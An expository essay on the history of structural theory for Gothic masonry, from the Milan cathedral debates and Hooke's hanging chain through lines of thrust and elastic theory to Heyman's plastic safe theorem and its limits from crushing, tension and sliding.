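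Ackerman made this exchange famous in 1949. He translated *scientia* as "theory" and saw an educated northern master confronting Lombards who lacked both theory and competence. Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield argue that *scientia* meant geometry and *ars* meant practical knowledge. The minutes support this reading, because they alternate between *scientia geometriae* and plain *scientia*, and the engineers' last reply pairs geometry with practice. Gray (2026), in *A New Perspective on "Ars" and "Scientia"*, also reassesses the older scholarship and stresses collaboration between masters from different countries.

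The engineers' knowledge of thrust is harder to judge. They are recorded as saying that pointed arches put no thrust on the piers, which is false. Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield think they meant that pointed arches push less than round ones, and that notaries distorted the meaning when they wrote it down in Latin. This is plausible, since Mignot himself complained that his opponents thought pointed vaults less of a burden. But the engineers' argument that "what is upright cannot fall" does not address the worry about sideways thrust.

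Mignot asked for a panel of four, six or twelve of the best engineers from Germany, England or France. In May 1401 the deputies instead questioned fifteen people about his design, including Mignot himself, two friars and two smiths. One of them, Onofrio Serina, pointed out that the design would raise the nave by 8 braccia. He found it strange that a man who thought the church too weak wanted to make it taller, and therefore weaker. Three others supported Mignot and refused to accept the decision against him. Mignot had left by the end of the year.

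The builders kept to the lower scheme. In 1410 they confirmed that the nave arches would spring directly from the capitals, against the wishes of one master who wanted them 4 braccia higher. The lantern was not built until after another great meeting in 1490. Mignot had predicted that the cathedral would collapse. It did not, although the displaced stones that Boothby and Coronelli photographed there show that it has moved.

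### Expert review at Girona

Expert panels like Milan's were normal on large Italian projects, even if its meetings look chaotic. Siena appointed several panels in the thirteenth century, and Florence made them a regular part of its administration in the fourteenth.

In 1416, the cathedral chapter of Girona in Catalonia asked twelve masters whether it could safely continue the church as one undivided nave, or whether a nave with aisles would be better. The masters disagreed about which design to prefer, and the chapter chose the single nave, whose vault still stands. *Designing the Widest Gothic Nave* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the nave's span as 22.98 metres, the widest of any Gothic nave. None of the twelve could have seen a Gothic nave that wide, so those who called it safe were applying what they knew from smaller churches.

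### The vaults that fell

In the video *Building a Cathedral without Science or Mathematics*, Bill Hammack offers the hundreds of cathedrals still standing after eight or nine centuries as proof of the masons' rule for walls. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the failures. Suppose builders put up 100 vaults by some rule, 20 fall within ten years, and the builders replace those with heavier ones. A visitor today would find 100 vaults standing and might conclude the rule never failed.

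The written rules went through a similar selection. Masons had about three centuries to abandon fractions that caused trouble before anyone wrote the rules down, so the written fractions may well be more reliable than the ones a master used in 1250.

Counting missing churches would not give the failure rate either, because fire, war and changes of taste also destroyed sound vaults. The famous collapses, such as Beauvais, are an unrepresentative sample, because chroniclers had more reason to record the fall of a cathedral choir than that of a parish vault. A useful estimate would need a list of all the vaults begun in some region, with the date and cause of each loss. Without such a list, a standing cathedral is good evidence that its proportions work on its own ground, but much weaker evidence about the rule behind them.

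### Did the masons have a theory?

Hammack uses the cathedrals to argue that engineering does not need science. He defines the engineering method as using rules of thumb to get the best result from the available resources in a poorly understood situation. Such a rule has a high chance of success but is not guaranteed to work. In his view, the masons' rule was never disproved and only became outdated when iron and steel replaced stone.

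He exaggerates how little the masons had to work with when he says that they knew no mathematics, could not read and had no measuring stick. Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield point to the official measures on the walls of many Italian town halls, the measuring rod that masters usually carry in paintings, and the widespread use of scale drawings by the fourteenth century. The masons knew little arithmetic, but they were skilled in practical geometry.

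Huerta thinks the masons did have a theory, though a different kind from modern mechanics. They expressed it in geometrical rules and tested it against buildings. The Milan records partly support him. In 1390 the deputies enlarged the piers and foundations of the crossing because these would carry more weight. Serina thought that a taller church would be weaker, and the engineers apparently knew that pointed arches push less than round ones. These are general beliefs about cause and effect, and a master could apply them to a church unlike any he had built. However, the word *scientia* is not evidence for Huerta's view if it simply meant geometry at Milan.

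The masters lacked a way to settle a disagreement before the vaults were built. Mignot predicted collapse and the engineers denied it, but neither side could calculate the thrust on a buttress or how much thrust would overturn it. A block model of the cross-section might have shown whether the buttresses would tip. The engineers relied instead on the strength of marble, the authority of Aristotle and the four evangelists.

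## What did science say about arches before the 1960s?

By the middle of the nineteenth century, an engineer with a drawing board could find in an afternoon the kind of thrust that Mignot and the engineers of Milan had argued over. Scientists reached that point indirectly, and by 1900 leading theorists had turned to a method that suited iron much better than stone. Galileo had objected in 1638 that large structures cannot keep the proportions of small ones, but the theory of arches began with a separate question about shape.

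### The hanging chain

In 1675 the English scientist Robert Hooke announced that he had found the true form of an arch, and published it as a Latin anagram. *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics* explains that an anagram let an author claim a discovery without revealing it. The solution came out only after Hooke's death. Newton Excel Bach's *Arches, anagrams and plagiarism* (2010) gives the translation as "As hangs the flexible line, so but inverted will stand the rigid arch".

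Each link's weight in a hanging chain is balanced by the pulls of its two neighbours. If the shape is turned upside down, each pull becomes an equal push, and the forces still balance. Because a chain can only pull, the inverted shape needs only pushes, which are the only forces a pile of stones can supply. A uniform chain hangs in a curve called a catenary, and unequal weights along the chain give other curves.

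A hanging chain swings back when disturbed, but the same links balanced upside down would collapse at a touch, so a real arch needs more than the right curve. Most arches also aren't catenaries. In 1697 the mathematician David Gregory addressed both difficulties when he added that an arch of another shape stands because a catenary lies somewhere within its thickness. A semicircular arch will therefore stand if its ring is thick enough to contain an inverted chain weighted in the same way as the arch.

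For most of the next century, theorists neglected this addition. According to *El análisis gráfico de equilibrio de arcos, bóvedas y edificios* (Huerta, 2024), English mathematicians made the force follow the underside of the arch exactly, and seem to have cared more about applying Newton's calculus than about building bridges. In France, Philippe de La Hire had calculated in 1695 how heavy each voussoir must be if the joints are perfectly slippery. His method required an infinite load at the lowest joints of a semicircular arch, because those joints are horizontal and a slippery horizontal joint cannot resist a sideways push.

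Around 1800 the Edinburgh professor John Robison pointed out that semicircular Roman bridges had stood for centuries without infinite loads. He concluded that friction holds the stones in place, and he allowed the path of the force to vary within the thickness of the ring. Gregory had proposed the same idea about a hundred years earlier, but Robison did not cite him.

### Danyzy's models and Poleni's chain

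Experimenters had meanwhile learned how arches fall. La Hire's later theory, of 1712, assumed that the upper part of a failing arch slides down like a wedge and drives the lower parts outward. In 1732 Augustin Danyzy tested this at Montpellier with small arches made of plaster blocks. Each arch broke into a few large pieces, which turned about the edges of the joints between them instead of sliding. When an arch stood on buttresses, they could tip over too. Danyzy had shown that arches can collapse by hinging at the joints, and his small models were good evidence about large arches.

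Pierre Couplet found the same mechanism by calculation at about the same time. He asked how thin a semicircular arch could be before hinges formed at its inner and outer faces at once. Heyman reports that Couplet's answer was a little over a tenth of the radius, with a trivial numerical error. In 1773 Charles-Augustin de Coulomb worked out the least and greatest thrust that an arch of any shape could exert without turning at a joint. He did not try to find the actual thrust between these limits.

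The most famous application of the chain was Giovanni Poleni's analysis of the dome of St Peter's in Rome, published in 1748. Long vertical cracks in the dome had alarmed Pope Benedict XIV, and three mathematicians reported in 1742 that the dome pushed outward harder than its iron rings and walls could resist. The pope then consulted Poleni, a professor at Padua.

Poleni imagined the dome cut into 50 slices like an orange, much as the cracks had already begun to cut it. Two opposite slices lean against each other and form an arch. He divided this arch into 32 parts, calculated the weight of each, and hung a chain carrying 32 weights in the same proportions. When he turned the chain's curve upside down and drew it to scale on a section of the dome, it lay entirely inside the masonry. Huerta regards the idea that the curve can pass freely between the dome's inner and outer faces as the most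 original part of the analysis.

Poleni concluded that the cracks did not endanger the dome, because the slices could stand even if they were completely separate. He still agreed that the dome should have more iron rings, and workmen installed them. The chain showed that the slices could stand as long as their supports did not move, and the rings helped keep the supports in place.

### The line of thrust

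Poleni's inverted chain is close to what engineers now call a line of thrust, the line through the points where the compressive force crosses each joint. An engineer can find this line by hand. Suppose an arch spans 8 metres and weighs 6 tonnes, and treat the weight as three loads of 2 tonnes placed 2, 4 and 6 metres from the left springing. Each support carries half the total, 3 tonnes. Assume a horizontal thrust of 4 tonnes.

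At the left springing, the force pushes 3 tonnes upward and 4 tonnes sideways. Its path therefore climbs 3 metres for every 4 it travels sideways, and is 1.5 metres high at the first load. That load cancels 2 of the 3 upward tonnes, so the path now climbs only 1 metre in 4. It rises another half metre to reach the middle of the arch, 2 metres above the springing. The right side mirrors the left, so the path falls to 1.5 metres and then to 0. This is the shape of a light cord hung with three equal weights, turned upside down.

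If this path lies within the masonry, the stones can carry their load by pressing on one another. A hinge can form where the path reaches the edge of the ring.

The English scientist Thomas Young defined the concept in 1817 and drew the line for Waterloo Bridge in London. His article appeared anonymously in a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Its language was so difficult that, in Huerta's judgement, it had no influence. The idea spread after others found it independently, chiefly Henry Moseley in England and Édouard Méry in France.

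Méry's paper of 1840 was clear enough for working engineers. He compared his lines with tests that Boistard had made around 1800 on model arches spanning 2.6 metres, and found perfect agreement. He also drew the lines at collapse for a vault on a pier, propped by a flying buttress against an outer buttress. This is the cross-section of a Gothic church, though Méry did not describe it in those terms. By 1840 engineers had a method that explained both how arches stand and how they fall.

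### Which line is the real one?

The example above assumed a horizontal thrust of 4 tonnes, but the forces can also balance with other values. A smaller thrust makes the path taller. With 3.2 tonnes, the same loads give a path that rises to 1.88 metres at the first load and 2.5 metres in the middle. A thick ring may contain both paths and the infinitely many paths between them.

The engineer William Henry Barlow demonstrated this in 1846 with a model arch that had four small slips of wood in each joint. He could pull three slips out of each joint, and the arch would stand on the ones that remained. By changing which slips he left in, he made the force take a different path through the same arch under the same load.

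Engineers wanted to know which path the thrust follows through a real arch. Moseley argued that the supports push back no harder than necessary, so the true line is the one with the least thrust. The German engineer Hermann Scheffler adopted this view in 1857. Karl Culmann of Zurich, whose 1866 book popularized graphical methods, claimed instead, without proof, that the true line is the one closest to the middle of the ring.

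William Rankine, a Scottish engineer, offered a more useful answer in 1858. He judged an arch secure if it was possible to draw a line of thrust within the middle third of the ring's thickness. The fraction comes from the way a force spreads over a joint. Let the force P act at a distance e from the centre of a joint of thickness d, and assume that the stress varies in a straight line from one edge to the other. For a strip of arch one unit wide, the stress at the edge further from the force is

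P/d × (1 − 6e/d).

This falls to zero when e = d/6. If the force moves further from the centre, part of the joint is no longer in compression and begins to open. The whole joint therefore stays in compression as long as the force is within the middle third, d/6 to either side of the centre. Aita (2026), in *Masonry Arches*, credits the idea to the French engineer Claude-Louis Navier, who worked a generation before Rankine. She notes that engineers still misname it "Méry's method", although Méry used a different limit based on the strength of the stone.

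Rankine's wording matters more than his fraction, because his rule required only that a satisfactory line could be drawn, regardless of where the force actually ran. This is very close to the safe theorem of plastic theory, but he had no proof that one such line was enough. Many engineers treated the middle third as a limit on the actual force, a standard that even a stable arch with three hinges fails.

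Aita finds the whole search for the true line confused. Moseley had recognised that an arch is stable if any line that balances the forces lies wholly inside it, so there was no need to find the true one. Finding it also required knowing how the arch deforms, because infinitely many lines balance the forces.

### Winkler's single answer

In 1879 Emil Winkler, a professor in Berlin, supplied the missing information from elastic theory, which engineers had developed to calculate how solid bodies bend and compress under load. Three numbers fix a line of thrust: the horizontal force at the crown, the height at which it acts, and the vertical force between the two halves of the arch. Winkler treated the arch as one continuous elastic piece, fixed rigidly to its supports, and required that its ends not move apart, sink relative to each other or turn. Those three conditions determine the three numbers,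 and therefore a single line of thrust.

He also showed that in an arch of uniform thickness this line runs close to the centre of the ring, as Culmann had guessed. The method was attractive because it gave a definite stress at every joint and brought stone arches under the same theory as the iron bridges that engineers were then building.

Elastic theory's weakness is its assumption that the supports do not move. Heyman compares the problem to a four-legged table on a stone pavement. The theory gives the force in each leg if all four stand on a rigid floor. But if one leg is a fraction of a millimetre off the ground, the force in it is zero, whatever the calculation gives, and a slight shift of the table can lift a different leg.

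A stone arch is at least as sensitive. For example, a parabolic arch might have a span of 10 metres, a rise of 2.5 metres and a ring half a metre thick, and carry only its own weight. Its masonry might have a density of 2.1 tonnes per cubic metre and a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per square millimetre, a plausible value for old work. By Winkler's kind of calculation, the line of thrust runs almost exactly along the centre of the ring. If the supports move apart, the same theory puts the line outside the middle third at the springings before the movement reaches half a millimetre. At a little over 1 millimetre, the line would reach the edge if the ring remained whole. In practice the joints open first, and the calculation no longer applies because it assumes an uncracked elastic arch.

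No builder can guarantee that two piers on soil will stay still to within half a millimetre for centuries. The supports of a new vault may easily move by tens of millimetres at decentering alone. As they spread, the line of thrust becomes taller and the thrust falls, until the arch turns on three hinges at its lowest possible thrust. Moseley had chosen this line, so his answer describes a typical cracked arch better than Winkler's does. But his answer isn't generally true either, because the thrust rises to its maximum if the supports move towards each other. The position of the line depends on movements nobody can know in advance, so there is no single true line to find.

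Winkler knew about such disturbances. He discussed yielding supports and temperature changes, and suggested building temporary hinges into new arches to control where the force would pass. His followers mostly used the equations without heeding his warning.

### The Austrian tests

The Austrian Society of Engineers and Architects ran experiments that seemed to settle whether elastic theory applied to masonry. Near Vienna, its committee built arches spanning 23 metres in stone, brick and concrete, and loaded one half of each until the arch collapsed. It published the results in 1895. Under small loads, the deflections grew in proportion to the load, as elastic theory predicts, and the committee took this as confirmation.

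But its own drawings show that as the loads increased, the stone and brick arches cracked at a few joints and turned about them, just as Danyzy's plaster blocks had done more than 160 years earlier. Both observations are sound. A newly built arch with careful joints and firm supports may well behave elastically under a light load. The committee went wrong by applying measurements from that early stage to the arch's whole life, including its collapse.

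Angelillo and Huerta Fernández (2018) call the adoption of elastic theory "a huge step backwards" in the understanding of arches and vaults. Both are committed to Heyman's approach and were introducing a journal issue in his honour, but the evidence largely supports them. In the 1930s, heavier road traffic made engineers reconsider old masonry bridges, and experimenters repeated the nineteenth-century tests on arches of separate blocks. They found that cracks substantially changed the results of elastic analysis. Even so, elastic models became popular again in the 1960s because computers could solve the equations easily.

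The flaws in Winkler's theory probably mattered more for old buildings than for new bridges. His line is one of the lines that balance the loads, and an engineer who kept it well inside the ring generally obtained a sound arch. But in a cathedral that had been cracking and leaning for six centuries, the supports had moved far more than the theory allowed. For about eighty years after Winkler, the accepted theory therefore described masonry less well than the lines of thrust it had displaced.

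### The engineers who kept drawing

Many architects and engineers kept using the older method because it was quick and suited the buildings they worked on. In 1877 the French engineer Paul Planat followed the forces through a complete bay of a Gothic church, from the vault down to the buttresses. Huerta considers this the first such analysis of an entire building. Karl Mohrmann, an architect and professor in Germany, added more than 200 pages on Gothic equilibrium to the 1890 edition of Ungewitter's handbook. Antoni Gaudí in Barcelona used hanging models and drawn lines of thrust to design new forms.

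This work could answer questions that elastic calculations handled badly, though theorists dismissed it as crude or approximate. Bombing in the Second World War left the nave piers of the church of St Mary in Lübeck leaning by as much as 52 centimetres. The engineer Klaus Pieper drew lines of thrust through the damaged structure as it stood, with its leaning piers and missing masonry. He used these lines to judge the church's stability, calculate the stresses and size the ties that would make it safer.

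Pieper relied on the same assumption as Rankine's rule, that one satisfactory line of force is enough, though no one had yet proved this for masonry. Under that assumption, he did not need to know how the piers had come to lean or which of the possible lines the force actually followed.

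## How does plastic theory show that a vault is safe?

The proof that Rankine and Pieper lacked came from engineers designing steel frames. The forces in a real frame, like those in a cathedral, depend on small accidents that nobody can predict, so elastic theory can't determine them. The engineers instead calculated the load that would make the frame collapse, rather than how it carries its load from day to day.

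### From steel frames to stone

Between 1928 and 1936 the British engineer John Baker worked for the Steel Structures Research Committee. His task, according to *Contribution to the history of plastic analysis methods in steel construction*, was to write a rational code for the elastic analysis of frames. But *Establishment of plastic design in the UK* reports that very small defects in manufacture or construction greatly affected the state of a structure. In tests to collapse, however, the load at which a steel structure failed seemed not to depend on those defects. Engineers at Bristol and Cambridge studied the "plastic" method, which is based on this collapse load, from 1936 onwards, and by 1948 the British standard for steel permitted it.

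A single beam shows why the defects don't change the collapse load. Suppose a steel beam of length L has both ends fixed in walls and carries an even load of w per metre. Let M be the bending moment at which the steel yields through its full depth. The bending moment is greatest at the ends, where it reaches M when w = 12M/L². The ends then turn like rusty hinges, still resisting with moment M, but the beam stays up because its middle is stiff. It collapses only when the middle yields too, at w = 16M/L². If one wall had sunk slightly beforehand, one end would have yielded earlier and the other later. The beam would still collapse only once both ends and the middle had yielded, so the collapse load would still be 16M/L².

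The Hungarian engineer Gábor Kazinczy had described this behaviour in 1914. Kaliszky credits him with founding limit analysis, or plastic theory, because he saw that a beam keeps its strength until successive hinges turn it into a chain of bars. According to *Theorems of Limit Analysis*, the Soviet engineer Aleksei Gvozdev first presented the general theorems in 1938, and Rodney Hill proved them independently in 1950. An English translation of Gvozdev's paper did not appear until 1960.

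Jacques Heyman joined Baker's team at Cambridge after graduating. In his dissertation, *The Failure of Ductile Structures*, he reported that the theory was ready for use in designing steel frames. He then spent a year in the United States with William Prager, one of the theory's main developers. In 1956 Heyman, Baker and Michael Horne published a book on steel frames. Angelillo and Huerta Fernández describe it as the first book on structural analysis to state the theorems and use them for design.

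Kooharian had already applied the same ideas to stone and concrete arches in 1952. In "The Stone Skeleton" in 1966, Heyman followed a hint from Prager and set out the conditions under which the theorems for steel would hold for masonry. He then used the theorems to explain the vaults, flying buttresses and piers of Gothic churches.

A masonry joint can turn like a steel hinge, although stone does not yield as steel does. The steel hinge resists turning because the metal keeps pulling and pushing at its yield stress, while the masonry joint resists because a compressive force P holds the stones together. If the joint has a thickness t, that force can move at most t/2 from the centre before the stones pivot on their edge, so the joint resists a bending moment of up to P × t/2. At that limit, the joint keeps turning without any increase in resistance, which is the behaviour plastic theory describes.

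### Heyman's assumptions

Heyman assumed that masonry has no tensile strength, that its compressive strength is unlimited, and that stones cannot slide on one another. Because masonry has no tensile strength, the compressive force must stay inside it at every joint. Because its compressive strength is unlimited, the force can act right at the edge. Because the stones cannot slide, they can move only by turning about their edges or separating. Angelillo and Huerta Fernández point out that engineers had calculated arches on these assumptions throughout the nineteenth century.

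Bagi's *When Heyman's Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems Fails* (2014) adds an assumption that Heyman left unstated. Heyman treated the blocks as rigid, so the vault keeps the geometry shown on the engineer's drawing under load.

On this basis Heyman stated the safe theorem for masonry. If an engineer can find one line of thrust that balances the loads and lies entirely inside the masonry, the structure will not collapse under those loads. The theorem's counterpart, the unsafe theorem, starts from movement instead of force. If an engineer can find a way for the structure to hinge in which the loads do more work than the hinges absorb, the structure will fall.

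### Why one line of thrust is enough

The proof uses virtual work. Work is a force multiplied by the distance its point of action moves in the direction of the force, and it is negative if the point moves against the force. When forces are in balance, the total work they do in any small imagined movement is zero.

A buttress makes a simple example. Suppose it is 3 metres deep, weighs 60 tonnes and stays in one piece, and a vault pushes on it horizontally with 5 tonnes at a height of 10 metres. The ground must push back with 60 tonnes upward and 5 tonnes inward. Taking moments, the thrust shifts the ground's push outward from the middle of the base by

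5 × 10 / 60 = 0.83 metres.

The outer edge is 1.5 metres from the middle, so the force passes 0.67 metres inside that edge, and the line of thrust is within the masonry.

Suppose the buttress tips outward about its outer foot by one part in a thousand. Its centre of gravity rises by 1.5 millimetres, so its weight does −60 × 1.5 = −90 tonne-millimetres of work. The vault's push moves forward by 10 millimetres and does 5 × 10 = +50, so the two loads together do −40. The base lifts by 0.67 millimetres at the point where the ground was pushing, and that push does 60 × 0.67 = +40. The total is zero, as it must be.

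The ground could not supply those 40 units if the buttress really tipped. Once the base lifted, the ground would touch the buttress only at its outer foot, which does not move, and a force at a fixed point does no work. The loads would have to tip the buttress by themselves, but lifting the weight would take more work than the thrust would do, so the buttress stays where it is. At a thrust of 9 tonnes, the line reaches the outer foot and the two amounts of work are equal. At 10 tonnes, the loads do 10 units of net work and the buttress topples.

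The argument for an arch has the same steps, with more joints:

1. Find a line of thrust that balances the weights and lies inside the ring.
2. Imagine any small movement in which the stones turn about the edges of their joints.
3. At each joint that opens by an angle θ, the line passes some distance x from the edge on which the stones turn. The stones separate there by x × θ. The compressive force P pushes them apart, so it does work of P × x × θ, which is positive.
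4. The total work is zero, so the weights must do the opposite amount:

   work of the weights = −(sum of P × x × θ over all the joints that open).

5. This is negative for every possible hinging movement. The arch would have to lift its own weight in order to start falling, so it does not start.

Step 4 also shows why nobody has to know where the force really runs. The work done by the weights depends only on how heavy the stones are and how far each one rises or drops, so a different line inside the ring would give different values of P and x at each joint but the same sum. The real force may follow another path, and that path may change when a pier settles, without affecting the result.

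In his technical autobiography, *Skeletons*, Heyman condensed the idea to "If a structure can stand, then it will". He applied it to his example of the rocking table. The calculated forces in the four legs describe one possible way for them to carry the load. If the legs can yield a little without snapping, that is enough to show that the table is safe.

Bagi notes that neither Kooharian nor Heyman gave a precise proof for masonry. The proof for steel does not carry over automatically. Steel designers usually start from a frame that stands and ask how far they can increase the load. A cathedral's load is mostly its own weight, and reducing that weight evenly cannot make an unstable arch stable, because halving the weight of every stone halves every force but leaves the line of thrust where it was. In 1992 Mario Como published a rigorous proof for masonry that resists no tension anywhere,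 even inside the stones, and Bagi built on it for separate blocks. The outline above follows her reasoning.

### The thinnest semicircular arch

An arch held firmly at both ends needs four hinges to collapse. Three hinges divide it into two rigid pieces, which form a triangle with the ground between the supports, and a triangle cannot change shape. A fourth hinge turns the triangle into a four-sided linkage, which can fold. The hinges must alternate between the inner and outer faces because neighbouring joints open in opposite directions as the linkage moves. As a load at one point on the arch grows, the line of thrust bends towards it until only one line fits inside the ring, touching the two faces alternately at four places.

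An arch can also become a mechanism under its own weight alone if its ring is thin enough. In the 1730s Couplet asked how thin a semicircular arch can be, which amounts to asking how many lines of thrust fit inside it.

Suppose a semicircular arch has a clear span of 18 metres and a ring 2 metres thick, so the middle of the ring has a radius of 10 metres. Let W be the weight of half the arch and H the horizontal thrust. The best place for the line of thrust to start is the top of the ring at the crown, 11 metres above the springing.

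If H is too large, the line is too flat and leaves through the outer face at the springing. The half-arch has its centre of gravity 6.37 metres from the middle of the span, and the outer edge of the springing is 11 metres from it. When the line just reaches that edge,

H × 11 = W × (11 − 6.37), so H = 0.42W.

If H is too small, the line drops too steeply and cuts through the inner face partway down. The critical joint is 61 degrees round from the crown. The stones above it weigh 0.68W and have their centre of gravity 4.84 metres from the middle of the span. The inner edge of the joint is 7.87 metres from the middle and 4.36 metres above the springing. When the line just touches that edge,

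H × (11 − 4.36) = 0.68W × (7.87 − 4.84), so H = 0.31W.

Every thrust between 0.31W and 0.42W gives a line of thrust inside the ring, so the arch is safe. When the same calculation is done for thinner rings, the two limits are closer together.

| Thickness of ring, 18 m span | Least thrust | Greatest thrust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 0.25W | 0.44W | many lines fit |
| 2.0 m | 0.31W | 0.42W | many lines fit |
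| 1.5 m | 0.35W | 0.41W | many lines fit |
| 1.02 m | 0.40W | 0.40W | one line fits |
| 0.9 m | 0.41W | 0.39W | no line fits |

At a thickness of 1.02 metres, the only possible line of thrust touches the outer face at the crown and both springings, and the inner face once between the crown and each springing. That makes five hinges, one more than collapse requires, because both halves of the arch reach their limit together. This thickness is 1/17.6 of the span, which Huerta rounds to 1/18.

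The exact figure depends slightly on how the mason cuts the joints. *Thrust layouts in masonry gravity structures* collects several published values as fractions of the ring's mean radius. Heyman obtained 0.106 by dividing the arch into vertical strips, and Ochsendorf obtained 0.1075 with joints that point to the centre. Another researcher let the joints slope in any direction and reached 0.082, but many of those joints would slip. With a friction coefficient of 1, which is high for stone, the value rises to 0.104.

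An arch should be thicker than the bare minimum, and Heyman introduced the geometrical factor of safety to measure this margin. It is the actual thickness divided by the least possible thickness. For the 18-metre arch, a factor of 2 means a ring about 2 metres thick, and a factor of 3 means about 3 metres. Huerta gives 2 as the usual value for arches. A line of thrust fits roughly within the middle half of the ring with a factor of 2 and within the middle third with a factor of 3, so Rankine's old rule amounts to requiring a factor of 3.

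This factor measures how far the line of thrust can move before the ring folds, whether the cause is a spreading pier, a badly set-out curve or a roof beam resting on one side. Unlike the factors steel designers usually use, it doesn't measure spare load capacity, so an arch with a factor of 2 may not be able to carry twice the weight at its weakest point.

### Cutting a vault into arches

An engineer can analyze a barrel vault by imagining it cut into a row of arches. If each arch can stand alone, their forces together form one balanced set for the uncut vault. The safe theorem requires only one such set, so the argument holds even though the real vault may well carry some of its load in other directions.

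A bare semicircular barrel vault with a span of 10 metres must be at least 57 centimetres thick, but Gothic webs of that span are often only about 20 centimetres thick. They can be this thin partly because masons packed rubble behind the lower part of the vault. The line of thrust can pass out of the thin shell into this filling and continue to the wall, so only the shallow upper part of the arch has to contain it. Huerta compared two barrel vaults with the same geometrical factor of 3, one with good filling up to half its height and one without. The filled vault could be a quarter as thick. Its thrust was lower by nearly the same proportion, its buttresses measured about a quarter of the span instead of about a third, and the whole design used 40 per cent less masonry.

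By that comparison the least thickness for the 10-metre vault falls to about 14 centimetres. A pointed profile can lower it further, but the corner at the top of a pointed arch doesn't match the line of thrust, which is a smooth curve under an even load. A concentrated weight there puts a matching corner in the line, so the heavy carved keystones of Gothic arches also helped to hold them up. A small tower on the crown of the Puente del Diablo, a medieval bridge at Martorell in Catalonia, serves the same purpose. Huerta warns that taking the tower down to rebuild it might endanger the thin ring below.

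A rib vault requires one more stage. The engineer imagines each web cut into parallel strips, each a small arch spanning from one diagonal rib to another. Strips from two neighbouring webs meet at each point of the rib and push on it from different sides. Their combined force runs along the diagonal down to the corner of the bay. The vault is safe if the strips contain their own lines of thrust and the rib, together with the masonry around it, contains the line along the diagonal.

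An engineer can calculate the total thrust from half the bay, just as from half an arch. If that half weighs 20 tonnes, with its centre of gravity 2 metres in from the springing and its crown 4 metres above the springing, the outward push is 10 tonnes, or 5 tonnes at each of the two corners. The buttress in the earlier example could easily resist this push. A complete check continues in the same way through the wall and any flying buttress to the ground, and it must use the same thrust on both sides of every joint. A check that uses one thrust for the vault and a different one for the buttress does not show that the church is safe.

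### When stone crushes

Stone has limited strength, so a real hinge needs a strip of stone deep enough to carry the force. Half of the 2-metre-thick arch ring, in a slice 1 metre wide, weighs about 63 tonnes. Sandstone that crushes at 20 newtons per square millimetre could carry this force on a strip only 3 centimetres deep. At a fifth of that strength, a cautious figure for old masonry with poor mortar, the strip would be 16 centimetres deep. The hinge would then form about 8 centimetres inside the face instead of at the face. This slightly reduces the safety of a ring 2 metres thick, and greatly reduces the safety of a slender shaft or a wall with a loose rubble core.

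The allowance grows with the size of the structure. For semicircular sandstone arches with a geometrical factor of 2, Huerta calculates that stress begins to govern the design at a span of about 128 metres. Large masonry bridges come much closer to that point than churches do. The mean stress in the 70-metre bridge at Morbegno is 7 newtons per square millimetre, more than five times the figure for the main pillars at Beauvais.

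Boothby and Coronelli think Heyman dismissed crushing too easily, and their evidence from Milan includes a vault rib whose stone has failed at its base. A reviewer of their commentary doubted that the photographs showed compression failure and suggested tension or shear instead. Boothby and Coronelli replied that the cracks in the small column run vertically, as they do when stone splits under too much compression, but they accepted that the rib probably failed by compression and shear together. The stone has failed in these places even though the building is not overloaded on average, but the failures do not show how much safety the cathedral has lost.

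Engineers can account for crushing without giving up the theory. Archie-M, a program for checking masonry bridges, replaces the line of thrust with a band wide enough for the stone to carry the force without crushing. *Plastic Limit Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from Budapest University of Technology and Economics, describes the method. The band, like the line, must fit inside the masonry.

### When joints resist tension

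The assumption that masonry has no tensile strength usually errs on the safe side. Boothby and Coronelli cite a study of bridges in which a tensile strength of half a newton per square millimetre or less could double the calculated collapse load. They also cite a comparison in which the side walls above a bridge arch strengthened it considerably. An old structure may therefore be much safer than calculated, and a bridge owner who relies on the calculation may ban lorries or pay for repairs unnecessarily.

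This extra strength helps explain tests on existing bridges, but a builder cannot count on it for centuries, since one wet winter or a slight settlement can open the joint.

### When stones slide

Sliding is harder to deal with because it invalidates the proof. In step 3, the compressive force always does positive work as a joint opens. Friction acts along the joint, so if the stones also slide, the friction in the engineer's trial solution does work too, which may be positive or negative. We then can't tell the sign of the work done by the weights, and the conclusion no longer follows.

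Bagi showed that this can happen even when friction is unlimited. In her simplest example, a rigid figure of a boy wearing a heavy backpack sits on a bench, with the combined weight falling outside the part that the bench supports. Two contact forces with enough friction can balance him in a calculation, but he still tips off, because the surfaces separate as they move sideways and friction never acts. She also gives an arch of five blocks that collapses in a similar way, although a balanced set of forces exists for it.

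Another exception, unrelated to friction, is a structure balanced on a point or an edge. A pyramid balanced on its point has a valid line of thrust, straight down through the point, but a touch will topple it. A touch will also topple a leaning stack of two blocks when the force passes exactly through the edge of the joint. The distance x is zero there, so the sum in step 4 is also zero, and the proof does not rule out collapse.

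Bagi's corrected theorem therefore adds the condition that every way the structure could hinge must open at least one of the points where the trial forces act. When that condition holds, the structure is safe against all movements in which stones only turn or separate squarely. Its safety against movements in which stones shift sideways is unproved unless the engineer can find a solution with no friction in any joint.

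The exceptions matter less for an ordinary arch than they might seem to, because an arch with a geometrical factor of 2 has a line of thrust well inside the ring, unlike the balanced pyramid. In the five-block arch, the combined force on the top block lies outside that block, so the block must resist tension within itself. Heyman's original wording excluded this case by assuming that masonry has no tensile strength. Later writers allowed it when they applied his condition only to the joints, because real stones do resist some tension. Bagi is concerned about complicated three-dimensional structures, where a similar arrangement could be hidden among hundreds of blocks and a computer would classify it as safe.

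Ordinary sliding is the more common danger. Boothby and Coronelli describe how, when the supports of an arch with heavy walls above it spread, the upper part drops like a wedge, much as La Hire imagined in 1712. They say that nobody can yet fully explain this. Another example, from the Budapest slides, is the Umberto Bridge in Turin, where several stacked rings of masonry can slip.

For steel, the two theorems approach the same collapse load, one from below and the other from above. Daniel Drucker showed in 1954 that friction can leave a gap between the two answers. A joint that slips may open much less than the theory requires, and the true collapse load can then depend on the order in which the loads and movements occurred. LimitState:RING, another program for bridges, checks for sliding as well as hinging. It assumes that joints open more readily than they do, but the Budapest slides report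 that its results are usually on the safe side when compared with tests. This is good practical evidence for the arches tested, but it does not replace the missing proof.

### When the supports move a long way

The engineer draws the line of thrust for the structure's shape at the time of the survey. Small movements of the supports do not matter, which was the theory's great advantage over Winkler's. Large movements change the shape, so the old drawing no longer applies. The three cracks in a settled arch act as hinges and are harmless, but if a support keeps moving, they are enough for the arch to collapse.

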